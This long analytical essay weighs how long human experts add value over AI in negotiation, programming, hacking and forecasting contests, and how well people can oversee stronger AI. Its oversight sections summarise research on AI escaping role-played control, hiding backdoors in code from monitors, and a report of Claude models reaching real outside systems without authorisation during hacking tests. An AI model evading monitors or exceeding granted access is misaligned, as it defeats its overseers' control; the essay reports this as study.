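Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weak. The published statistics for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of about $4, so the experiment could have missed a saving of $3 an item from aggressive instructions, which is more than the better model saved. The experiment also tested only one feature of the instructions, aggression, and the MIT contest suggests that aggression is not a reliable way to win. No group of expert negotiators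 took part.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found larger differences between people. Their participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over cars. The participants' gender and personality helped predict the results, although the agents had no information about either. The researchers call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goals "machine fluency", and it varied significantly from person to person. According to notes from a talk on the study, poor instructions set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones were richer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that results varied more between these agents than between people bargaining directly.

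The two studies can both be right. Project Deal gave people different models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that Imas and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied the people. If everyone has the same model, differences in instructions can decide who gets the better deal.

A stronger general model may not be the best negotiator. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with people and found that the stronger ones did not negotiate better. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-size model that learned by trial and error and was rewarded for the value of its deals. It earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. Someone who can train a model for the task may therefore beat someone who writes excellent instructions for a general one, although the people who trained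 this model still had to choose its reward.

### Can AI prepare a better competitor than an expert can?

In 2025, programs written by AI usually could not beat programs written by graduate students. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis and Goel (2025) held a tournament between programs that ran delivery companies, bidding against each other for parcels and then planning routes for their vehicles. Four AI models wrote 40 of the programs. Students on a graduate course had written another 12 in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and university staff had written five simple ones.

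Student-written programs took the top five places over 38,304 matches. The best student program won 97% of its matches, and the best AI-written program, written by GPT-5, won 85%. A simple program that bid the same amount for every parcel finished above 33 of the 40 AI-written programs. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's code, the new version ranked tenth.

These students had two to three weeks to write their programs while also doing other coursework. The researchers chose eight who had reached the late stages of the course tournament and four whose programs did well against the simple programs, so they were better than typical students but not established experts. The researchers fixed bugs in the AI-written code by sending error messages back to the models, but left the students' code alone. Some student programs lost matches because they crashed, so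 the students' lead could have been larger.

The models received their instructions in several forms. Averaging the published win rates gives a rough test of whether AI could write better instructions than people:

| Source of the instructions | GPT-5's programs | Programs by all four models |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 71% | 53% |
| Second researcher | 69% | 38% |
| GPT-5's rewrite of the first researcher's instructions | 74% | 45% |

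GPT-5's rewrite of the instructions helped GPT-5 slightly but made the other three models worse on average. Luck could explain these differences, because each model wrote only two programs from each set of instructions. Two programs from the same model and instructions differed by 21 points on average. In one DeepSeek pair, one program won 71% of its matches and the other won 12%.

That much variation makes extra attempts valuable. If test matches could identify the better of two programs, writing a second one would raise the win rate by about 11 points on average. Software can run those matches, so allocating computing power this way takes little expertise. Deciding when to abandon an attempt takes more judgement. When some models had failed to fix a bug after 5 to 15 tries, the researchers found that only starting again worked. But the winning system at the BSides hacking contest already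 restarted stuck agents automatically.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models without a human directing them. Eight models wrote programs to play six games, including poker and a tank battle, and revised them after each round using records of earlier play. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the 25,200 rounds between models, but it won no rounds against a bot written by an expert human programmer.

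That comparison used one expert's bot in one game, so Yang and colleagues also ranked human-written bots for two games and had four of the models play their way up from the weakest. In its best runs, GPT-5 mini got past 57 of 58 bots in one game and 260 of 264 in the other. The paper describes this as a substantial gap between models and human experts, but only the very best human-written bots stopped GPT-5 mini in those runs. The models had an advantage, because they could revise their programs for up to seven rounds against each bot, while the bots never changed.

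The models were worst at the kind of judgement a director might supply. All except the two Claude Sonnet models made changes that neither the game records nor their own tests supported in more than 65% of rounds. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes most often, but in only 56% of rounds. The instructions already suggested testing, so repeating the advice might not have helped, but a harness that rejected untested code might have. Yang and colleagues tried a harness with more tools, which moved the models by at most two places in the ranking. In the university hacking contest, however, the choice of harness made a large difference.

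Newer systems have overtaken the best human programmers in at least some contests. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2025, an OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the division for open-ended problems. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system easily beat every human competitor. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The next day the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

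The 2026 result weakens the argument that people will keep choosing better strategies after AI has taken over the routine coding. It does not settle the question, because the contest did not test whether Dębiak could have improved the system's score by directing it. AtCoder's open-ended problems also do not require a program to anticipate an opponent's bids or moves, and Danassis and Goel do not seem to have repeated their auction tournament with 2026 models.

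People also build the systems that win. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built ALE-Agent and entered it in another AtCoder contest for open-ended problems. The agent took the lead with its first submissions, two hours after the start, and won. A specialist who can no longer write the best program may still build the best system for writing programs, at least until AI does that better too.

### Do agents now write better instructions than people?

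They can when they have a way to test them. Many agents can load "skills", which are folders of reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared skills that people had prepared with ones that the agents wrote before starting work:

| Agent | Change with human-prepared skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | +18 to +25 points | −8 to −12 points |

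The agents had to write those skills before seeing how well they worked. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent based on GPT-6 Luna study failed attempts, write up to four revised versions of each skill and test them. The agent also asked a separate AI reviewer to reject useless changes. Agents passed 60.7% of trials on 83 tasks with the resulting skills and 56.4% with human-prepared ones.

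The lead equals three or four extra tasks, so luck may explain some of it. The people who prepared the other skills also had no chance to revise them after seeing GPT-6 Luna's mistakes. An expert with the same test results might have done better than the agent, or might have helped it find improvements faster. Still, the revising agent used the same model as the agents doing the tasks, so the model did not need a stronger AI to direct it.

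The system also took over other parts of the director's job. It decided how to divide its testing budget among skills, and it revised its own method for improving them. Without revisions to that method, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with human-prepared skills. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring outside the system's control so that it could not raise its results by changing the test.

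### Domain knowledge or skill with AI?

Skill in directing AI and skill in the contest itself both seem to help, but the evidence does not separate them well. The human-prepared skills in SkillsBench show that knowledge of how to do a task remains useful when someone writes it down for a recent model. Experience with AI also helped people in the university hacking contest. No study here compared negotiators or programmers who had only one of the two kinds of knowledge.

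Danassis and Goel's experiment suggests that domain knowledge is hard to pass on through instructions alone. The first researcher's instructions included pitfalls the teachers had discussed with students over several years, yet the resulting programs still lost to those written by the best students. Choosing the right model helped more. Across all the forms of instruction, GPT-5's programs won 67% of their matches, while the other three models averaged between 31% and 37%. A novice who knew which model to use could have beaten an expert who chose badly, but that advantage disappears once everyone uses the same model.

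Better tools may help novices catch up. In Project Deal, employees did not have to write a full set of instructions because Claude asked them what they wanted. Novices can also use skills that experts have published, though this is not yet easy. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded skills in 62% of runs when the right ones were already in its workspace, but in only 44% when it had to search a collection of about 34,000. An expert who knows which skill to use still has an advantage, though better search would reduce it.

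Novices may also fail to learn because they can't tell when their agent has done badly. In Project Deal, 28 people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 11 preferred Haiku's. Competitive programmers get a score after every attempt, but someone who overpays for a used bicycle may never find out. None of these studies followed experts and novices through several generations of models, so it is unclear whether the gap between them is closing.

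### Will AI automate directing next?

People who expect skill in directing AI to last can point out that each new model has different weaknesses, which someone has to learn to work around. Experts also know things about their field that no model has been given. The students' success in 2025 and the value of human-prepared skills in 2026 both support this view.

The opposing argument is that AI can practise directing like any other task. An agent can try many instructions, strategies and harnesses and keep whichever scores best. The results from Skill∞ and AtCoder fit this argument better than the older results do, and they come from stronger models. Skill in working around a model's weaknesses also loses its value if the next model doesn't have them.

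How long each job lasts probably depends on how quickly and easily an agent can test its choices. A puzzle or programming contest can return a score within minutes, so experts may lose their advantage in directing AI soon after they lose it in playing. In trading, it can take years to tell a good strategy from a lucky one, which leaves more room for human judgement but also makes it harder to prove that the judgement is good. In bargaining, an agent can practise on simulated opponents, but only its owner can say whether a purchase is worth having. In Project Deal, for example, one agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned.

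## How long does the human edge last, and can its end be forecast?

The human edge in chess probably lasted well over a decade after computers caught up with the best players, but in hacking it may last only a few years. Some published forecasts of when AI would match human experts have been quite accurate, but experts can remain useful after AI matches them. Hardly anyone has predicted when experts would stop being useful, and few contests collect the data needed to check.

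### The fields on one timeline

| Field | AI alone level with leading experts | Last good evidence that people improved on AI alone | When no edge could be measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess | 1997 | 2014 | No suitable test since 2014 | Modest for 2014, thin since |
| Correspondence chess | Unknown, because AI may not enter alone | 2017, from one player's games | 2020s, when nearly all top games became draws | Weak |
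| Go | Late 2010s | None, though people beat top programs with one trick in 2023 | No test | Weak |
| Hacking puzzles | Not yet at the hardest finals | February 2026 | 2026, at easier events | Weak to modest |
| Live hacking | Not yet in contests lasting days | None | No test | Very weak |
| Red-teaming AI models | 2026, for attacks the AI had practised | 2025 | No test with the newest attackers | Modest for 2025 |
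| Share-price forecasts | Between 2001 and 2018 | 2018 | No published test since | Good but old |
| Forecasts of world events | 2026 | Only a small pilot, from 2025–26 | 2026, in one study of crowdfunding | Weak |

Many of these dates are when someone last ran a test, not when the edge ended. For example, nobody seems to have repeated the 2014 freestyle comparison, so the edge could have disappeared a year later, or it could survive in some positions today.

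The starting date for chess is also debatable. Deep Blue was a single machine with specially designed chips. In 2006 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The last evidence of a human edge came 17 years after Deep Blue's win, but eight years after Deep Fritz's.

### Why hacking may not follow chess

A simple model shows why the pace of progress matters. Suppose an expert stops helping once the AI is L points stronger than the expert, and the AI's lead grows by r points a year. Then

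years of useful help = L / r

The 2008 version of Rybka that Naroditsky used was about 240 rating points weaker than the Stockfish of 2014, which implies progress of roughly 40 points a year. If an expert stopped helping once AI led by 500 points, the edge would last 12.5 years at that rate, or 2.5 years if AI improved five times as fast. The 500-point figure is only an illustration, and hacking has no agreed rating scale. But AI has recently improved very quickly at hacking, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network showed.

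Chess engines were also narrow. They could calculate moves, but for years people had to compare engines, look up an opponent's habits and decide which line deserved another hour of analysis. A language model can do the equivalent jobs in hacking, and the winning system at the BSides contest already had one model coordinating the others. AI that takes over the hacking can therefore start to take over directing it soon afterwards.

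But the rules of chess never change, whereas new software brings new kinds of weakness, and contest organisers can write harder puzzles. The human edge in hacking could therefore disappear at one event and reappear at the next, while in chess it more likely faded only once.

### How forecasting bots caught up with professionals

Forecasting tournaments provide the best series of measurements. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten "Pros", who are among its best human forecasters, with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams give probabilities for the same future events, and the bots cannot see the Pros' answers. The score uses logarithms. For a yes-or-no question it is

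bot team's score = 100 · ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the Pros 61%, the bots would score about −20.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores for six tournaments. The ranges come from Metaculus's earlier analyses, except the last, which follows from the p-value that Wilson reports:

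| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, and either team could have been several points better than the other. If questions varied as much as they did in spring, it would take about 19,000 questions to distinguish a lead of 0.26 points from luck.

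Nobody could have predicted the tie from the first four results. A straight line fitted to them slopes downwards and would have put the bots at about −30 by spring 2026. Metaculus's analysis of the fourth tournament found "no clear trend emerging". The next published comparison, less than a year later, showed the bots almost level.

Much of the improvement probably came from better software around the models. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which give each model the same instructions and a summary of the news. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten of the bot tournament, according to Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that good software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. People built that software before the questions opened.

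Individual rankings still favour people. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings depend more on luck than the team scores do, because one person or bot among many can easily have a good season.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, shows a similar trend. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Cup, which no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Persistence also matters in the Cup. In spring 2026 only 54 of the 1,130 human entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which a bot can do without tiring.

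### Do people improve the bots' forecasts?

The Metaculus tournaments compare people with AI, but the Pros may have used AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models. If they relied on them heavily in these tournaments, the summer tie was closer to one between human-AI teams and AI alone, which suggests that the human edge was small. But the Pros may have used weaker tools than the best bots did, and Metaculus did not control what help they had.

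The spring results suggest that people and bots could complement each other. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones, and led by 3.5 on numerical ones. Using the Pros' forecasts for the first two types and the bots' for the rest would have beaten the bots alone by about two points per question. But that split was chosen in hindsight and from small samples. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, confirming a two-point gain would take about 320 new questions.

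In one pilot study, people did work with AI while forecasting. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults to forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. They discussed the questions in teams of three, but each person gave their own forecast. The study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, here multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 25.

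| Forecaster | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| AI alone, each of the two best models | – | 4.6 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI had a lower average error than any of the models alone, although their lead over the best models was too small to rule out luck. These nine scored higher than the other participants on perspective-taking, curiosity and intellectual humility. Intelligence test scores did not predict how accurate people were with AI.

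This is weak evidence of a human edge. Ming grouped people afterward by how they had worked, so the successful group may just contain the most capable people. The average error for all 42 people who had AI was about 13.6, far worse than AI alone. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers made almost twice the models' average error, which is odd. They may have asked the questions badly or at a different time, in which case the conditions were not equal. Ming plans a larger study that will fix the timing of forecasts relative to the market.

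In a second experiment, combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best AI model alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so nobody knew the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. The researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the result is only weak evidence of what people could contribute by questioning the AI as it worked.

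Other studies show that AI improves people's forecasts, which is a different question. In one study of 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more to a group than a stronger one whose errors overlap with the group's. But another AI model can also supply independent errors, which is why the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included the model Grok. A human forecaster therefore has to add something that a second or third model would not.

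### How did the published predictions do?

Kasparov claimed that a good process could beat a strong computer but did not say how long that would remain true, so later results could limit his claim but not prove its timing wrong. In *Average Is Over* (2013), Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for work in general, predicting that people who worked well with intelligent machines would prosper. His prediction was mainly about pay, so it could come true even if the human edge in chess disappeared, though chess would then be a less reassuring example.

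In early 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that software engineering was in a "centaur phase", in which people and AI together outperformed either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he pointed to chess, where 15 to 20 years earlier a person checking an AI's moves could beat the AI alone, but no longer could. The 2014 tournament suggests that people kept this edge until somewhat later.

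"Very brief" is also too vague to score. OpenAI's win at AtCoder in 2026 fits Amodei's view but did not test human-AI teams. Amodei gave a clearer deadline in an earlier forecast, saying in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) judged that this proved largely true at Anthropic. A forecast based on what a leading laboratory can do may therefore come true there before it does elsewhere. For the same reason, the human edge could end among the best-equipped competitors well before it ends for everyone else.

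Predictions about forecasting are easier to check. Many concern ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

| Who made the prediction | When | Predicted date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver, statistician | 2025 | 2035–2040 | Much too late for ForecastBench |
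| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | 2026–2027 | About right |
| Forecasting Research Institute, from a trend line | October 2025 | November 2026 | About four months late |
| Superforecasters, median | February 2026 | 2028 | Still open |
| AI experts, median | February 2026 | 2030 | Still open, but looks late |
| General public, median | February 2026 | 2033 | Still open, but looks late |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* includes Silver's and Cowen's estimates and the trend line. The institute gave a 95% range of December 2025 to January 2028 for AI to match superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The February survey was about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, which is harder than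 matching it, so its median dates could still be right. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the benchmark shows. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the benchmark has to adjust for differences in difficulty between old and new questions. Many questions also concern weather, sports or financial data, which suit AI. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also noted early in the year that superforecasters were far ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, but by July a system from Cassi AI ranked above them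 on those questions too.

Those market questions have another problem as a test of AI alone, because entrants see the current market price, which reflects other people's judgement. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI that does well may be adding little to what people had worked out, and it might become less accurate if people stopped betting in those markets.

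Metaculus separately projected, by extending a straight line, that its own simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. That date has not arrived, but the best custom-built bots have already nearly caught up. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from May 2026, still described the Pros as well ahead, based on results up to mid-2025. The spring tournament that showed a near tie had already stopped taking forecasts by then. Metaculus published the result on 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, so anyone who relied only on published comparisons would have been months behind.

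### Which signs should people track?

No single measure shows when the human edge is ending, but five together would give a reasonable warning:

| Measure | Sign of a shrinking edge | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of AI alone | It rises towards the best human-AI teams | People secretly help the AI, or budgets differ |
| Gap between experts and novices using the same AI | It narrows | Novices improve while top experts keep their lead |
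| Spread among the top teams | It narrows | The contest is too easy to separate them |
| Success rate of overrides | It falls below the break-even rate | People override less often and only in easy cases |
| Draws or full scores | They become common | An edge still exists but can no longer affect the score |

The rank of AI competing alone is usually the earliest sign that the human edge is ending, because contests already publish rankings. That rank has to be measured against human-AI teams rather than unaided people.

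Any measure of the gap between experts and novices needs separate figures for the very best competitors. In Debono's sketch of how AI may have changed hacking contests, players with little skill now start with high scores, results barely improve across the middle of the skill range, and only the most talented still pull ahead. The sketch is not based on data, but if it is right, an average over all players could make expertise seem to have become worthless even though the top specialists still matter.

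Overrides are probably the most informative measure. With g and c again standing for the gain from a good override and the loss from a bad one, overriding pays only when the share that succeed is greater than

break-even success rate = c / (g + c)

Overrides break even at a 50% success rate if a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, and at 75% if a bad one loses three times what a good one gains. It takes about 400 overrides to distinguish a 55% success rate from 50%. A chess player who overrode the engine five times a game would reach that number in 80 games, although choices made in the same game are not fully independent.

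To calculate the success rate, organisers would have to record what the AI was about to do before the person changed it. This is easy in forecasting, because the AI's probability and the person's can be scored against the same outcome. In hacking, researchers could save a copy of the agent just before a hint and let the copy continue without it. Chess players could play on from the same position several times with the AI's move and several times with the person's. The same records would show whether experts were right to leave the AI alone when they didn't step in.

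When most games end in draws, as in the correspondence chess final that Tani describes, or most entrants get full scores, organisers should move to unbalanced positions or harder puzzles before concluding anything about the human edge.

A reasonable rule is to treat the human edge as over when AI alone matches the best human-AI teams at two successive events with equal resources, and overriding the AI no longer improves results. The events must be hard enough to separate stronger teams from weaker ones. Organisers should also decide beforehand what size of edge is too small to matter, because no finite number of games can show that the edge is exactly zero.

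### How long might experts still help?

The estimates below are the author's inferences from the evidence in each field, not published forecasts. They count from December 2026 and cover only human help during the contest, not preparation. They assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its 2026 pace and that all sides can use the best systems. About one in three of these ranges could easily turn out to be wrong.

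| Type of contest | Time until experts add nothing measurable | What would overturn the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chess from normal openings | Already reached, or nearly | Experts with an engine clearly outscore the same engine on equal hardware |
| Easy and medium hacking puzzles | Already reached, or nearly | Experts' hints regularly raise a current agent's score at equal cost |
| The hardest hacking finals | 1 to 3 years | An unattended agent wins within months, or hints still rescue the best agents in 2030 |
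| Live hacking matches of about an hour | Already reached, or nearly | Agents with an expert beat identical agents without one |
| Network defence lasting days | 1 to 4 years | Unattended agents soon match professional teams, or experts still improve them in 2031 |
| Finding new weaknesses in AI models | 2 to 5 years | An automated attacker finds everything a large crowd finds in a new product |
| Short-term forecasts of public events | 0 to 2 years | Adding Pros' forecasts improves the best bots over several hundred questions |
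| Long-term investing with private information | 5 years or more | An AI with the same private information does as well without the expert |

The range for the hardest hacking finals rests partly on the AI entrant's 18th place at Codegate in July 2026, which left plenty of room for improvement. Forecasting bots went from a clear defeat to a near tie in less than a year. If AI makes a similar jump in hacking, it could match the best teams on its own in 2027, and experts might then help for another year or two. They would help for longer if they can keep finding new kinds of weakness that agents miss.

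In red-teaming, human experts may lose their edge on familiar products and regain it when a new kind of product appears. They would lose it more permanently if automated attackers learned to build their own practice scenarios.

The human edge in forecasting could also last longer than the table suggests if the questions change. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. They are harder to score because the condition may never occur. De Neufville adds that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change that, not only its probability. Experts might still help with such questions after they stop making ordinary forecasts more accurate.

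The estimate for investing is the least certain because good evidence takes so long to collect. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one startup founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another who said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. People whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if both accounts are accurate, they show only that AI can make money alone, and an expert with private information might still have helped it make more.

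## Can people still check an AI they can no longer help?

People can sometimes catch an AI's mistakes after they have lost the ability to improve its results. This is much easier when they can check the results against something other than their own judgement. Any beginner can confirm a chess engine's checkmate, but there is no equivalent way to confirm that a company's AI is safe. Asking people to routinely approve an AI's actions seems to be a weak check, even when the actions are simple. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people stopped only 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands.

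### Why a captured flag reveals little about a strategy

Someone who could never have broken into a server can still submit the flag an agent found there to confirm that the agent got in. The check takes a second and gets no harder as agents improve. A business strategy or an estimate of risk is harder to check. The results may arrive years later, mixed with luck, or never arrive, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. Without those results, the only check is another judgement, which takes much of the same knowledge as the original one.

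Contests therefore make supervision look easier than it usually is, because people can check an AI's work by its score. AI also tends to do best where scoring rules exist. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making code faster. They were significantly weaker on other work. This suggests that people lose their edge first in the tasks that are easiest to check.

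Even with a captured flag, a supervisor may know that a break-in worked but not that it hit the wrong target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the open internet.

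### When a bad player makes a useful alarm

A person who should never override an AI may still be useful as its supervisor. The reviewer in the earlier override example notices half of an AI's errors but also objects to one in ten of its good choices. If the AI errs in 100 of 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who overrides it at every objection fixes 50 errors and creates 990 new ones.

Now suppose each objection triggers a further check that always finds the right answer and causes 2% as much loss as an error. The reviewer raises 1,040 objections. The resulting checks prevent 50 errors and together cause as much loss as about 21, so the reviewer now helps, with no change in skill.

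Human review works only if there is a reliable way to check the reviewer's doubts. Programmers can often run tests, but a board that doubts an AI's ten-year plan may have nothing better than a second opinion. The reviewer must also keep noticing errors as the AI gets stronger.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats it as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, the Houdini, that tries to get past it. Each AI model has one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. As in chess, the difference between the two players' ratings gives the chance that the Guard wins. A Guard rated 200 points below the Houdini should win 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below should win 9%.

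These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers compared them with general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that a model needs some minimum general ability to play at all, and that its skill then rises in a straight line with general ability until it reaches a ceiling, where there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. Recognising checkmate has a very low ceiling, so a beginner can do it as well as a grandmaster.

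The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains more from general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
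| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played scenario | Guard | 9.4% |

The Debate result is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

The rates assume the number of stages that gives the highest chance of success. At each stage, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then does the checking at the next stage. Suppose a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 general points ahead, and each general point adds one point of skill in either role. With two stages, and so one model in between, each check succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. A third stage lowers the total to 56%, because every stage is another chance to fail.

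Repeated oversight has the same problem. If each round independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% after 69 rounds.

No people took part, so these figures don't measure how likely a person is to supervise an AI successfully. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans. Stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard than those of weaker models. The games are better evidence that a wide gap hurts the overseer than of how wide a gap is safe.

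### What helped people check facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked paid raters and an AI with a search engine to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the raters' majority vote was correct for 80.6%.

The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked because people were better at some of the sentences and the AI's confidence could be used to identify them. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain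 may be slightly exaggerated.

They also tried nine ways of helping the raters. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71% without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A debate between two AI-written arguments neither helped nor harmed.

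Showing raters the search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's conclusion, was the only kind of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. When raters had this help on the uncertain sentences, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

By a later round of tests, the accuracy of raters working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A company would have to keep retesting the help it gives its reviewers.

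### Why later experiments gained less

Two studies extended this work to harder and more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks involving expert knowledge, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans and lying models.

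| Study | AI alone | People alone, by majority vote | Gain from combining them, over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | +1.6 points, or +3.6 with evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points on average |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. None of the methods for choosing between their answers came close to that score. Xu and colleagues found that their AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not show when to ask a person.

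People also corrected fewer of the AI's errors when AI helped them check its answers. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order. These raters corrected 20.6% of the AI's errors, compared with 36.7% for raters without this help. A second method, which divided each task into parts and asked people to review or complete them, lowered the share from 36.2% to 21.8%. Average accuracy barely changed, even though people corrected about 40% fewer errors, because they also rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers. The study did not assign raters to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

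Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on questions where the AI was unsure. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Splitting tasks into parts raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents but did not improve deception detection. They suspect the parts covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI was being deceptive.

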